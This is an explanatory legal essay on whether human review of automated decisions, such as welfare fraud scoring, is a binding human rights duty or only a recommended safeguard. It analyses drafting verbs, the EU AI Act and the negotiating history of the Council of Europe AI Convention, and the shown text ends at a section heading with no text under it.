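# Is human oversight of AI decisions a binding human rights obligation or a preferred safeguard?

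## The question and the legal terms it turns on

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can review, approve, correct or stop what the system produces while it is in use. Public agencies and companies use automated systems to help decide who gets a welfare benefit, a loan or a job, and many of the laws and guidelines on such systems recommend that a person keep some control over the result. Lawyers disagree about whether human rights law goes further than these recommendations, which are not binding, and obliges states to provide human oversight.

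In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency runs a model over its open claims every night. The model gives each claim a fraud score, and when a score passes a threshold, the payment system cancels the next payment and sends a letter. Nobody at the agency opens the file. An honest claimant loses a month's rent money because two branches of the same employer reported the same wages, which made the claimant's income look twice as high as it was. Does any law require the agency to have a person check?

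Something close to this happened in Australia, where the Robodebt scheme matched tax office records against the income that welfare recipients had reported between 2016 and 2019. Discrepancies often led to debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that employees were formally responsible for validating these notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. An agency could satisfy a badly drafted duty to "have a person check" with the same inadequate review.

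### Four arrangements that share one name

People use "oversight" for at least four arrangements, and the claimant would fare quite differently under each.

In what lawyers call ex ante review, a caseworker opens the flagged file before the payment stops. If the caseworker notices the duplicate wages, the rent money arrives on time. In ex post review, the payment stops first, the claimant objects, and a caseworker then examines the decision and can restore the money, perhaps weeks later. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, named both forms in the explanatory report to its AI Convention and joined them with "or". Even if that sentence were law, it would not require a caseworker to review the file before the payment stops.

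The agency might instead let people deal with an employee by telephone or at a front desk. This is useful, but it is not a review if the employee can explain the letter but cannot change the decision.

Institutional oversight is even further from the individual file, because auditors, data protection authorities and national human rights institutions supervise the system as a whole. If an auditor discovers next year that the model wrongly flags people with duplicate wage records, the agency may repair it for later claimants, but this claimant's file may stay closed. In *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (2025), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso insists on this distinction because Article 8 of the AI Convention uses the word "oversight" to refer broadly to systemic and institutional supervision. The word's presence in a treaty therefore does not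 prove that there is a duty to review individual decisions.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as deliberate human activity, often spread across an organisation, that monitors a system and intervenes to reduce its risks. This includes a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report, a designer who retrains a model after its performance drifts, and a compliance officer who orders the retraining. The definition probably better describes how a hospital keeps a system safe, but it is too broad for the legal question, because the welfare agency could meet much of it without anyone reading the claimant's file.

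### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a loop. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, for instance, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches to oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this vague image with a test of causation. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch.

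They illustrate the difference with an established scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Silence therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. If the agency's caseworker is off sick, the claimant's payments continue under an approval rule but stop after 48 hours under a 48-hour veto rule.

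This distinction is separate from whether review happens before or after a decision takes effect. A caseworker with a veto window is on the loop, but still reviews the decision before it takes effect. Someone who reads the system's logs every week is also on the loop, but can only change how the system treats future claims. An appeal that reopens one past decision may be the arrangement that matters most to the claimant, but it is hard to classify this way because Baum and Laux are concerned with systems at run time.

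Having a human in the loop does not guarantee care either. Baum and Laux define a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when the signature is purely routine, and they treat the right causal position as typically necessary for effective oversight but never enough without information, capacity and authority. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest arrangement, and it becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. For AI agents that plan and act across long tasks, approval of every action is impossible by design. A legal duty to keep a human in the loop would therefore be far more demanding than a duty to offer a veto or an appeal, and anyone who argues that "human oversight" is an obligation has to specify which of these the state owes.

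### What makes a norm binding

The claimant can tell the agency "you had to", and not merely "you should have", only if the norm has a source that the law recognises as able to create duties, an addressee who owes the duty, and content definite enough to separate compliance from breach. "A caseworker must examine the file before payment stops" is definite enough, but "appropriate safeguards" is too vague because the agency can answer that it audited the model last spring. The claimant also needs a remedy, meaning a body that can hear the complaint and order something done about it.

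*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a similar list from political science. It measures how far states have turned an international commitment into law along three dimensions, each a matter of degree: obligation (whether the rule legally binds states), precision, and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). The list omits the addressee, presumably because the paper is about commitments between states. An analysis of AI has to include the addressee because the party that runs the model may well be a company.

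A state can breach a treaty even if nobody can sue over it, so a rule can be binding without a court to enforce it. Still, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 31* (2004) interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring states to provide accessible and effective remedies, including reparation for victims. LSE's *International Human Rights Law* explains that a person must normally exhaust domestic remedies before complaining to an international body, unless those remedies would be ineffective or unreasonably slow.

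The documents that mention human oversight differ widely in legal force:

- A treaty binds the states that accept it through ratification or accession.
- A statute binds whomever the legislature names in it, companies included, and national courts enforce it.
- A judgment binds the parties to the case, and later courts may draw on its reasoning to decide what older rules require.
- Soft law consists of recommendations, declarations and guidelines that states adopt without binding themselves legally.
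- Commentary, such as an explanatory report, helps readers understand a treaty and creates no duty of its own.

Soft law can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, was only a statement of aspirations when the UN adopted it, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *International Human Rights and the International Human Rights System*, and states took almost two decades to turn its contents into binding treaties. Until soft law becomes binding, the pressure to comply with it is mostly reputational, a weakness the Federation of American Scientists sees in today's voluntary AI standards. The UN committees' general comments fall in between, because they carry weight as expert readings of the treaties but no state ratified them.

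### Who owes what under a human rights treaty

Human rights treaties bind states. The UN Human Rights Committee takes "the state" to include every branch of government and every public authority, whether national, regional or local. A municipal welfare office therefore counts as part of the state, and the national government cannot excuse a violation by pointing out that another branch committed it or that domestic law allowed it.

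The Covenant obliges states to respect rights and to ensure them. The UN human rights office divides states' obligations into three duties, which the University of Michigan reproduces in its history of human rights standards. States must respect rights by not interfering with them, and protect people from abuses, including abuses by private parties. They must also fulfil rights by taking positive action so that people can enjoy them.

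In the welfare case the duty to respect comes first, because the state itself stopped the money. If the payment falls within a protected right, such as the right to social security, the agency has to justify stopping it. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to how those two treaties apply to AI, sets out the requirements for interfering with a right that states may restrict. The interference needs a clear and accessible basis in domestic law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means, and it must be free from arbitrariness, with proper procedural safeguards. A claimant could argue, without relying on a general duty to regulate AI, that a fraud model used without human oversight fails the last requirement.

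If a private insurer runs the same model and stops a disability payment, the claimant's grievance under the Covenant is with the state. The Covenant's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", in the Committee's phrase, which means that one private party cannot breach them against another. But the state may have violated the right by failing to take appropriate measures, or to exercise due diligence, against the harm the insurer caused. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 24* likewise starts from the premise that companies have damaged these rights because states failed to make them comply. Whatever statute the state passes binds the insurer directly, which is why human rights law usually reaches companies only through the state.

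The Council of Europe explains that the AI Convention requires states to make private actors, such as contractors, comply when they act on a public authority's behalf. An agency therefore could not avoid the Convention's requirements by outsourcing its model. For the rest of the private sector, states must address the risks but may choose how, and voluntary measures can count toward meeting that duty.

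### Two answers

Some lawyers hold that states already have a duty to provide human oversight, even if newer AI instruments omit it. They rely on *Airey v Ireland* (1979), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Convention rights must be practical and effective, not "theoretical or illusory". From this principle the Court developed positive obligations, which are duties to act against foreseeable risks to rights. Amoroso applies these obligations to AI by arguing that AI systems make unpredictable errors of kinds that people do not make, that a person in the decision process can prevent most of these failures or reduce the harm they cause, and that technical safeguards alone cannot currently do that person's job. If this is right, an agency fails to protect a claimant's right effectively when it lets a model stop the claimant's rent money and has nobody in a position to notice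 a duplicate wage record.

The opposing answer is that states must protect people's rights but may choose how. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". The European Court also leaves states a margin of appreciation, reasoning that national authorities usually know local needs and conditions better than an international court does. On this view, the agency could give a month's notice and keep paying in the meantime, program the system to set aside any claim with conflicting wage records, or repay wrongly stopped benefits at once with compensation. If such measures protect claimants as well as a caseworker would, there seems to be little reason for the law to require a caseworker.

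A state that picks a cheap safeguard and keeps cutting off honest claimants is in breach on either view, because freedom to choose the means does not excuse failure. The two camps disagree only about whether anything other than a person can protect the claimant well enough. If nothing else can, the state has only one option, and human oversight is obligatory in practice. If something else can, Amoroso's argument no longer establishes a legal obligation, though oversight may remain good policy. His argument therefore depends mostly on the factual claim that human judgement is irreplaceable. That claim could hold for an assessment of someone's disability and fail for a comparison of two wage records, and it could stop being true as the systems improve.

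## How "shall", "should" and qualifying phrases set the strength of an oversight clause

If a clause expressly required a caseworker to read the file, the claimant would not have to argue about whether software could protect people just as well. Many AI instruments contain sentences that look like such a clause. A lawyer can ask six questions to find out whether one of them has the source, content, addressee and remedy the claimant needs. The order of the questions matters because an unfavorable answer to an early one often settles the issue.

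1. Does the document have legal force, as a treaty, a statute or a contract does?
2. Does the sentence stand in an operative provision, or only in a preamble, a recital or a commentary?
3. Does the verb express an obligation, a recommendation or a permission?
4. Do other words soften the verb, such as "as appropriate" or "seek to"?
5. Who has to act?
6. What can the affected person do if nobody acts?

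Readers tend to start with the verb because it is easy to spot, so they infer duties that do not exist and overlook some real ones.

### Status and place come before the verb

The Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 political agreement on climate change, uses the word "shall". Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, points out that this does not make the Accord binding, because the document itself has no legal force. Similarly, if the UN General Assembly declared that states "shall guarantee human review of every automated decision", the declaration alone would not give anyone a legal claim. Not everything in a treaty is binding either, since treaties also contain recommendations, observations of fact and statements of opinion.

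Whether a sentence in a law is binding can depend on where it appears. Three people in Sweden stood trial over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed that, according to the charges, often has difficult calvings. A European directive barred member states from blocking the semen of bulls that another member state had tested and accepted. But one of its recitals, the numbered reasons that open a European law, read "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided", and the Swedish court asked whether this allowed Sweden to ban the breed anyway. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that it did not. A preamble "has no binding legal force", and a state cannot use it to depart from the act's provisions.

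The recital in *Nilsson* used "must" and still had no binding force, so a recital that uses "should" can hardly be binding. Sweden wanted to escape a rule, while the welfare claimant would want to establish one, but the Court's statement that recitals are not binding is general enough to cover both. Recitals still help judges interpret the articles that follow. In the same judgment, the Court read the pedigree recital together with the directive's testing system and concluded that the tests served the recital's purpose.

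The EU AI Act, a 2024 statute that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, addresses human oversight in both a recital and an article. Recital 73, *Human oversight* (2024), states that high-risk systems "should be designed and developed" so that people can oversee them, while Article 14, *Human Oversight*, states that they "shall be designed and developed" that way. The recital also recommends built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Article 14 does not require them, so a company that leaves them out does not breach Article 14 for that reason alone. The Council of Europe repeats the recital's sentence almost word for word in the explanatory report to its AI Convention, again using "should" and outside the operative text.

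### What the verbs conventionally mean

In the operative part of a binding text, a clause's strength depends mostly on its verb. In treaties, according to Bodansky, "shall" generally creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives permission. "Encourage" makes a weaker recommendation. Verbs such as "recognize", "acknowledge", "will" and "are to" record what the parties believe, expect or hope for.

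EU drafters follow similar rules. The Joint Practical Guide, a drafting manual shared by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, prescribes "shall" for binding provisions in English. It tells drafters to write recitals in non-mandatory language so that nobody confuses them with the articles. The "should" in Recital 73 is therefore standard for a recital and is weak evidence of how strongly the legislators felt about oversight.

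Technical standards have the strictest conventions. ISO and IEC, which publish most international technical standards, prescribe the verb forms in their drafting directives (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Shall" marks a requirement, which a user has to satisfy to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. "Must" sounds strongest in ordinary English, but in the directives it refers to a constraint from outside the standard rather than a requirement of it. Their example is that buildings in Japan must withstand earthquakes because the country is seismically active.

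Drafting conventions do not always agree. ISO/IEC accepts "is to" as a substitute for "shall". Article 3 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, provides that parties "are to" undertake ambitious efforts, and Bodansky counts this among the recommendations, expectations and understandings. A sentence such as "a caseworker is to examine each claim" could therefore be a requirement in a technical standard and an expectation in a treaty.

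Drafters can also create ambiguity by accident. "Payments may not stop before review" could forbid the agency to stop payments, or it could mean only that they might continue for a while. ISO/IEC tell drafters to avoid "may not" because of this kind of ambiguity. KANBrief (2015), the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warns that a careless choice of verb can be interpreted in unintended ways and leaves users of a standard uncertain.

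### The "shall" that almost stopped the Paris Agreement

States treat the difference between "shall" and "should" as real, most clearly in the last hours of the Paris climate negotiations. In the final text sent to delegations on 12 December 2015, Article 4(4) provided that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" with economy-wide emissions targets, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. The American delegation had expected "should" in both places. Friedman (2015) reported in *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis* that US Secretary of State John Kerry told the hosts the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed. A "shall" would have made the targets legally binding, and the Obama administration would then have had to take the agreement to a Republican-controlled Senate.

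The chief American negotiator called the word "shall" a clerical error that had appeared in no earlier draft. After hurried talks on the conference floor, the French presidency had the change read out in a list of typographical errors. The magazine Third World Resurgence reported that some developing countries disliked this "technical correction" but did not object in the celebratory mood of the final session. A Malaysian negotiator who led a group of developing countries told Friedman afterwards that "shall" had been the group's "super red line".

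Both sides fought over "shall" and "should" in the Paris Agreement even though it has no enforcement mechanism. That is strong evidence that governments regard "shall" as a different kind of commitment, but the American reason was largely domestic, since the President could join an agreement with "should" without a Senate vote. Bodansky found no definitive answer in the empirical studies on how far a binding verb changes what states do afterwards. He adds that a binding clause can backfire if it leads states to promise less or refuse to join. The drafters of an AI treaty face the same trade-off, because a binding duty of human review would not protect people in states that don't join.

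### Who has to act

Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement states that "support shall be provided to developing country Parties" but does not specify who must provide it. Bodansky reads such sentences as placing an obligation on the regime as a whole rather than on any single state. Plural wording such as "Parties shall" usually suggests a collective duty too, although the context can show otherwise. "Each Party shall" clearly creates a duty for every state.

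A sentence like "human review shall be available" also doesn't say who must provide the review. When the claimant complains, the agency and the software company can blame each other. The main rule in Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't have a person as its subject either, but another article makes providers, the companies that develop the systems, responsible for compliance. The claimant would still have a problem, because this "shall" binds the developer, who did not stop the payment.

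### How qualifiers weaken a "shall"

Some phrases replace a duty to achieve a result with a duty to try. Article 15(2) of the AI Convention, which concerns chatbots and similar systems, provides that each state "shall seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with a machine. If the same phrase governed human review, an agency would have to make a serious effort to review decisions, but missing one file would not in itself be a breach. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice explained that a state breaches this type of obligation if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it takes every available measure and still doesn't achieve the desired outcome. An agency that had idle caseworkers and reviewed nothing would struggle to meet that test.

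"Shall aim to" looks weaker still. Article 14 of the AI Act provides that human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an injury does not by itself prove a breach. Lawyers disagree about how much a stated aim requires. Bodansky reported in 2016 that most readers saw no legal obligation in Article 4.2 of the UN climate convention, which required developed countries to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning emissions to 1990 levels. In 2025 the International Court of Justice held that the commitments in that article are legally binding. It also held that a state meets a duty to adopt climate policies only if the policies are able to achieve the required goal. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a state can have no duty to hit a target and still have to adopt measures that could plausibly reach it. On that reasoning,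 an "oversight" screen that shows the reviewer a score and an "approve" button might fail Article 14 even though the Act prescribes only an aim. However, the Court was interpreting a treaty between states, and EU judges do not have to read the AI Act the same way.

"As appropriate" and "where feasible" leave the duty intact but let someone judge when it applies. It matters who judges, and whether a court can review that judgement. The climate convention requires states to take climate change into account in their other policies "to the extent feasible", and the International Court of Justice called this binding. It said much the same of "give full consideration", which gives states some discretion but still obliges them to act.

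A qualifier's effect also depends on which words it modifies. In the EU AI Act, "when technically feasible" applies only to oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. Article 14 also allows the provider to identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. If a built-in control is not technically feasible, the provider must therefore ensure oversight through deployer measures. "As appropriate and proportionate" has a broader effect because it qualifies how far the provider must enable people to understand the system, override its output or stop it.

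Other softening words are easier to miss. Many duties in the AI Convention require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe explains that a state's existing laws may be enough to comply. Thresholds also soften duties. Some of the Convention's duties on remedies apply only where a system "significantly" affects human rights or has "substantially informed" a decision, and states decide what those words mean. An agency might argue that its fraud score only prompted a decision that was based on the payment rules. That argument would be weak if the score stopped the payment automatically, but stronger if a caseworker glanced at the score and then decided.

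### The wording of four instruments

The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) and the OECD AI Principles, which OECD members and others adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are the best-known international texts that mention human oversight. Neither is a treaty. The table compares their wording with that of the AI Convention and the AI Act.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who has to act | Wording |
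|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, paragraphs 35 and 36 | Soft law | Member states | Oversight refers "not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." |
| OECD AI Principles, principles 1.2 and 1.4 | Soft law | "AI actors", meaning those who develop, deploy or operate AI | They "should implement mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or retire harmful systems. |
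| AI Convention, Article 15(1) | Treaty | Each state party | Each party "shall ensure" that "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" are available. Only the commentary by the Council of Europe adds that these "should, for instance, include human oversight". |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Statute | Providers of high-risk systems | Systems "shall be designed and developed" so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". |

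The texts in the table give the welfare claimant little protection. UNESCO's firmest sentence concerns life and death decisions, yet it still contains "as a rule" and "should". The OECD names human oversight only as an example of a safeguard. The 2019 version gave "capacity for human determination" as the example, so the revision made the reference to oversight explicit but did not change the verb. The AI Convention uses the strong verb, but it mentions a human reviewer only in a commentary, not in the article itself. Only the AI Act combines "shall" with human oversight in an operative provision, and it requires that a person *can* oversee the system, not that somebody open this claimant's file.

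### One clause in six strengths

Suppose a legislature is writing a benefits statute that gives claimants access to a tribunal, and it is choosing among six versions of the same sentence, ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. In a recital: "A caseworker should examine each claim before payment stops." The claimant cannot demand a review on this basis. If an article elsewhere promises "fair procedures", the claimant can cite the recital as a reason to read a caseworker into those words.

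2. In an article, like all the versions that follow: "The agency may have a caseworker examine a claim before payment stops." The claimant can ask, and the agency can refuse. The sentence is useful mainly against an agency that insists it has no power to delay its own system while somebody looks.

3. "The agency should have a caseworker examine each claim before payment stops." The claimant can ask why the agency ignored the recommendation. Courts in some countries would expect a public body to give a reason, but a shortage of staff would probably be good enough.

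4. "The agency shall seek to ensure that, where feasible, a caseworker examines each claim before payment stops." Now the claimant can demand evidence of effort. An agency that has never assigned anyone to the task is in breach. If it hired reviewers, gave them time and still missed this file, it probably is not.

5. "The agency shall ensure that, as appropriate, a caseworker examines each claim before payment stops." Effort is no longer a defence. The agency owes a review whenever one is appropriate, and the claimant can ask the tribunal to decide whether it was. The loss of a month's rent money is a strong case.

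6. "The agency shall not stop a payment until a caseworker with power to change the decision has examined the claim." The claimant can demand the payment simply because nobody opened the file, without proving that two branches of one employer reported the same wages.

The sixth version brings the largest practical gain. Under the fourth and fifth, the claimant has to argue about feasibility or appropriateness while the rent is overdue. Under the sixth, the agency has the power to stop the money only if the caseworker has carried out the examination, so the case is decided on the agency's own records. The sixth version still does not specify how thorough the examination has to be.

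### How a "should" can harden

A recommendation can gain force later, for example through public purchasing. Suppose the welfare agency buys its fraud model from a company and writes into the contract that the supplier "shall" follow the OECD Principles. The contract is binding, so it passes the first question in the reading order. But the Principles still contain "should", so the supplier can reply that it considered the recommendation and chose another safeguard. References to technical standards have the same problem. Under ISO/IEC rules, conformity depends on a standard's requirements, so a supplier can conform while ignoring every recommendation in it. A careful buyer therefore writes the safeguard itself as a requirement, such as "the supplier shall provide a screen on which a caseworker can halt any payment decision". Even then, the contractual right belongs to the agency, and the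 claimant usually cannot enforce it because they are not a party to the contract.

A treaty can likewise give legal force to a "shall" in a non-binding document by referring to it, while a "should" remains a recommendation. Most decisions of the yearly UN climate conferences are not binding, but the Paris Agreement requires states to submit new climate plans "in accordance with" one under which parties "shall submit" them nine to twelve months before the relevant conference. Bodansky concludes that this timetable became binding with the Agreement, and that later decisions can also become binding if their wording is mandatory.

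Technical standards for the AI Act can do more, because the European standards bodies write new wording. Article 14 is vague about what a reviewer should see or how quickly a stop button should work. The standards can turn such points into requirements with "shall", including points that earlier guidelines only recommended. When the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that departs from it has to show compliance in some other way, and many companies will prefer the safer route. Standards committees therefore have considerable influence over what human oversight means in practice, though they can only specify the duties that the Act already contains.

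Courts can also give a "should" legal weight by using it to interpret a binding rule. In *Nilsson*, the Court of Justice of the European Communities accepted that a 1988 recommendation on cattle was not binding, but considered that it could help to interpret the animal welfare convention under which a committee had adopted it. This did not help Sweden, because nothing in the recommendation's wording ruled out the breed at issue. A claimant who relies on a non-binding text therefore needs one that addresses the point in dispute, and a general reference to "human agency" might not be specific enough.

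The Paris Agreement commits states to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. At conferences in 2021 and 2023, the parties adopted decisions in which they "resolved" to pursue the lower figure, a verb that would normally express only an intention. The International Court of Justice treated these decisions as agreements among the parties about what the treaty meant, and concluded that 1.5°C had become its primary temperature goal. The verb mattered less than the parties' acceptance of the decisions and the decisions' connection to a goal already in the treaty. An AI treaty that promises effective safeguards could develop in the same way if its parties later agreed, even in soft language, that an effective safeguard includes human review.

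## How human review left the text of the Council of Europe AI Convention

Article 15 of the AI Convention promises people "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" but does not mention a human reviewer. The June 2022 draft contained a right to human review, but the phrase had gone from the articles by May 2024, when governments adopted the treaty. The published drafts show when the wording changed but not why. The reason could matter to the welfare claimant, because a court deciding what "effective" means might ask whether the negotiators rejected human review or merely left states free to choose it.

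### The wording, draft by draft

The Council of Europe first asked an ad hoc committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. In December 2020 the committee listed "the necessity to ensure sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that matter for human rights but "are currently not explicitly legally assured", as Amoroso recounts. This counts against the argument that human oversight was already a legal duty, though the word "explicitly" leaves room for an implied one.

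A year later the same committee asked for much more, recommending in its final paper that the treaty give people, "as a minimum", "a mandatory right to human review" of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) notes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* that the committee allowed an exception where legitimate competing grounds override the right.

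A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, then negotiated the treaty, and its chair proposed the first text. Article 7 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022) would have required states to ensure "that there is a right to human review". The right applied to decisions that an AI system took or substantially informed, if they affected a person's human rights or "legal rights and interests". A legal interest was enough, so the welfare claimant would not have had to prove that a benefit payment falls within a human right. The draft also covered private companies, which the 2021 recommendation had not. A separate paragraph gave people, "where appropriate", the option of dealing with a human.

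However, domestic law would govern how and on what grounds people could exercise the right. Article 8 also let states restrict it for purposes such as "the economic well-being of the country", if the restriction was necessary and proportionate. An agency short of caseworkers could have argued for limiting human review on that ground. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned that such broad exceptions could completely undermine the rights in Article 7.

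The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains both ALLAI's warning and an objection from Japan, which listed the paragraphs on human review and human contact among sixteen provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and hard to implement. Japan gave no reason specific to human review. The United States is not among the contributors to the compilation.

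According to Amoroso, the revised draft of January 2023 kept similar provisions in Article 20, as "additional procedural safeguards". The right to human review disappeared in July 2023, after the committee's first pass through that draft. Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required effective procedural guarantees in general terms and kept only "the option of interacting with a human", again where appropriate. That option would let the claimant speak to an employee, who might have no power to restart the payment. An asterisk marks the article as a proposal that the chair had drafted with the secretariat and the committee had not yet discussed, so the July draft doesn't show that governments had collectively rejected human review.

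Human review returned in a weaker form in December 2023. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month began Article 15 with the words "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]", followed by the duty to ensure effective guarantees. Recognising the importance of human review does not oblige anyone to carry it out. The draft also no longer included the option of human contact. Negotiators conventionally put square brackets around unsettled wording, so the brackets around "oversight" alone suggest that "human review" was the less disputed term, although states had reserved their position on every provision.

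The committee finished its work in March 2024 and dropped the opening words. Under the final Article 15(1), each state "shall ensure" that effective guarantees are available where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". Human oversight of individual decisions now appears only in the explanatory report. The Committee of Ministers, where member states' governments take decisions, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

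### Why the negotiators dropped it

Two Council of Europe institutions objected while the text could still change. On 13 March 2024 the Commissioner for Human Rights asked the negotiators to explicitly protect "the right to human review of automated decisions". The Commissioner treated this right as part of the right to an effective remedy, which Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already guarantees.

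On 18 April, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed eleven amendments in *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), better known as Opinion 303. In paragraph 9.6, it asked for a reference to "human review" in Article 15(1). Ævarsdóttir, the Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, argued that the reference mattered all the more because Article 15 applies only to systems with a significant impact on human rights. The Assembly asked only for a reference, not a right, so the "recognising" clause from December would have satisfied it. The ministers adopted the treaty a month later without such a reference.

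Nobody outside the negotiations can say for certain why human review was dropped from the text. The drafting group met behind closed doors, and only potential parties to the treaty could attend. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenary meetings for the Assembly, reports that the group settled some compromises, mainly on the treaty's scope, too late for meaningful debate in the plenary. Her account shows how a phrase could be removed without public discussion, but it doesn't explain what happened to the wording on human review.

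Amoroso, citing the news site Euractiv, writes that states outside the Council of Europe pressed for a weaker Article 15 and that the United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics believed the Council of Europe gave up stronger wording to win the signatures of the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which would let it claim the first global AI treaty.

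This explanation is plausible. All four countries signed, and Japan had put its doubts in writing. The final treaty also permits only one reservation, for federal states. A government that could not accept a right to human review therefore had to stay out or get the wording changed for everyone. But the evidence about the American position is second-hand, and the published drafts do not attribute the deletion to any state.

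### What paragraph 103 recommends

In paragraph 103 of the explanatory report, the Council of Europe writes that when AI systems take or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight". A review before or after the decision would count as oversight. Where appropriate, the overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

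The phrase "substantially informs or takes decisions" set the threshold for Article 15 in the December 2023 draft, but the final article uses a different threshold. The phrase remains in the commentary, probably because the drafters wrote that part for an earlier version and never updated it.

"For instance" is ambiguous here. It could mean that human oversight is one of several options a state may choose from, or that it is one of several things effective guarantees must contain. The claimant would prefer the second reading, because Article 15 requires guarantees to be "effective" and the commentary would then explain what that involves. The wording slightly favours the claimant, since the drafters wrote that effective guarantees should "include" human oversight, but "should" is weaker than "must". The paragraph also opens by describing Article 15(1) as a duty to keep existing guarantees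 "available and effective" when AI is involved, which doesn't sound like a new requirement.

Articles 8 and 16 add little. In the commentary on Article 8, the Council of Europe says only that states "are encouraged" to provide oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight". Article 16 requires states to identify, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and Amoroso counts human oversight among the measures it envisages. However, the Council of Europe assumes in the commentary that states are best placed to choose how to regulate. If a risk assessment shows that duplicate wage records keep cutting off honest claimants, the state must respond, but it may repair the software instead of requiring human review.

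### Applying the Vienna rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31(1), an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Procedural guarantees" ordinarily includes notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Human review would also qualify, but the phrase does not specifically mention it. The AI Convention's purpose is to keep AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This supports a demanding interpretation of "effective", which a complaint form would not meet if complaints led to no action. However, that purpose does not establish whether a person must handle the complaint.

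The interpreter then looks at the context, which Article 31(2) defines to include the preamble and certain related documents. A related document counts if all the parties agreed on it when they concluded the treaty, or if some of them made it and the others accepted it as connected with the treaty. Amoroso sees a case for including the explanatory report, since government experts helped to prepare it and no state seems to have formally dissented. But according to its opening disclaimer, the report "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it "may facilitate the understanding" of its provisions. The Council of Europe can give such a report a higher status. For example, the Committee of Ministers endorsed the explanatory report to a 2018 data protection protocol, and that report expressly forms part of the protocol's context.

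Article 31(3) adds the parties' later agreements on interpretation, their later practice, and other international rules that bind them. Once the AI Convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will be able to recommend how to interpret it. The Council of Europe explains that these recommendations will not bind states, but states should consider them in good faith as a possible "joint expression of opinion". Such a recommendation is the most realistic way for human review to gain weight under Article 15 without an amendment. The other international rules include human rights treaties, which are the starting point for Amoroso's separate argument from positive obligations.

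Article 32 allows interpreters to use supplementary evidence, including the preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. They may use it to confirm a meaning, or to determine one if the text is still ambiguous or obscure or leads to an unreasonable result. Amoroso treats the explanatory report as evidence of this kind, and Article 15 is vague enough to require it. He concludes that "should" marks human oversight as "the preferred approach" to the safeguards in Article 15, perhaps even the model example, but does not make it mandatory.

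His conclusion seems right, and it probably doesn't depend on the report's status. Even if every party had formally endorsed paragraph 103 as part of the treaty's context, they would have agreed only that states *should* provide human oversight, which is still a recommendation.

### Does the deletion count against human review?

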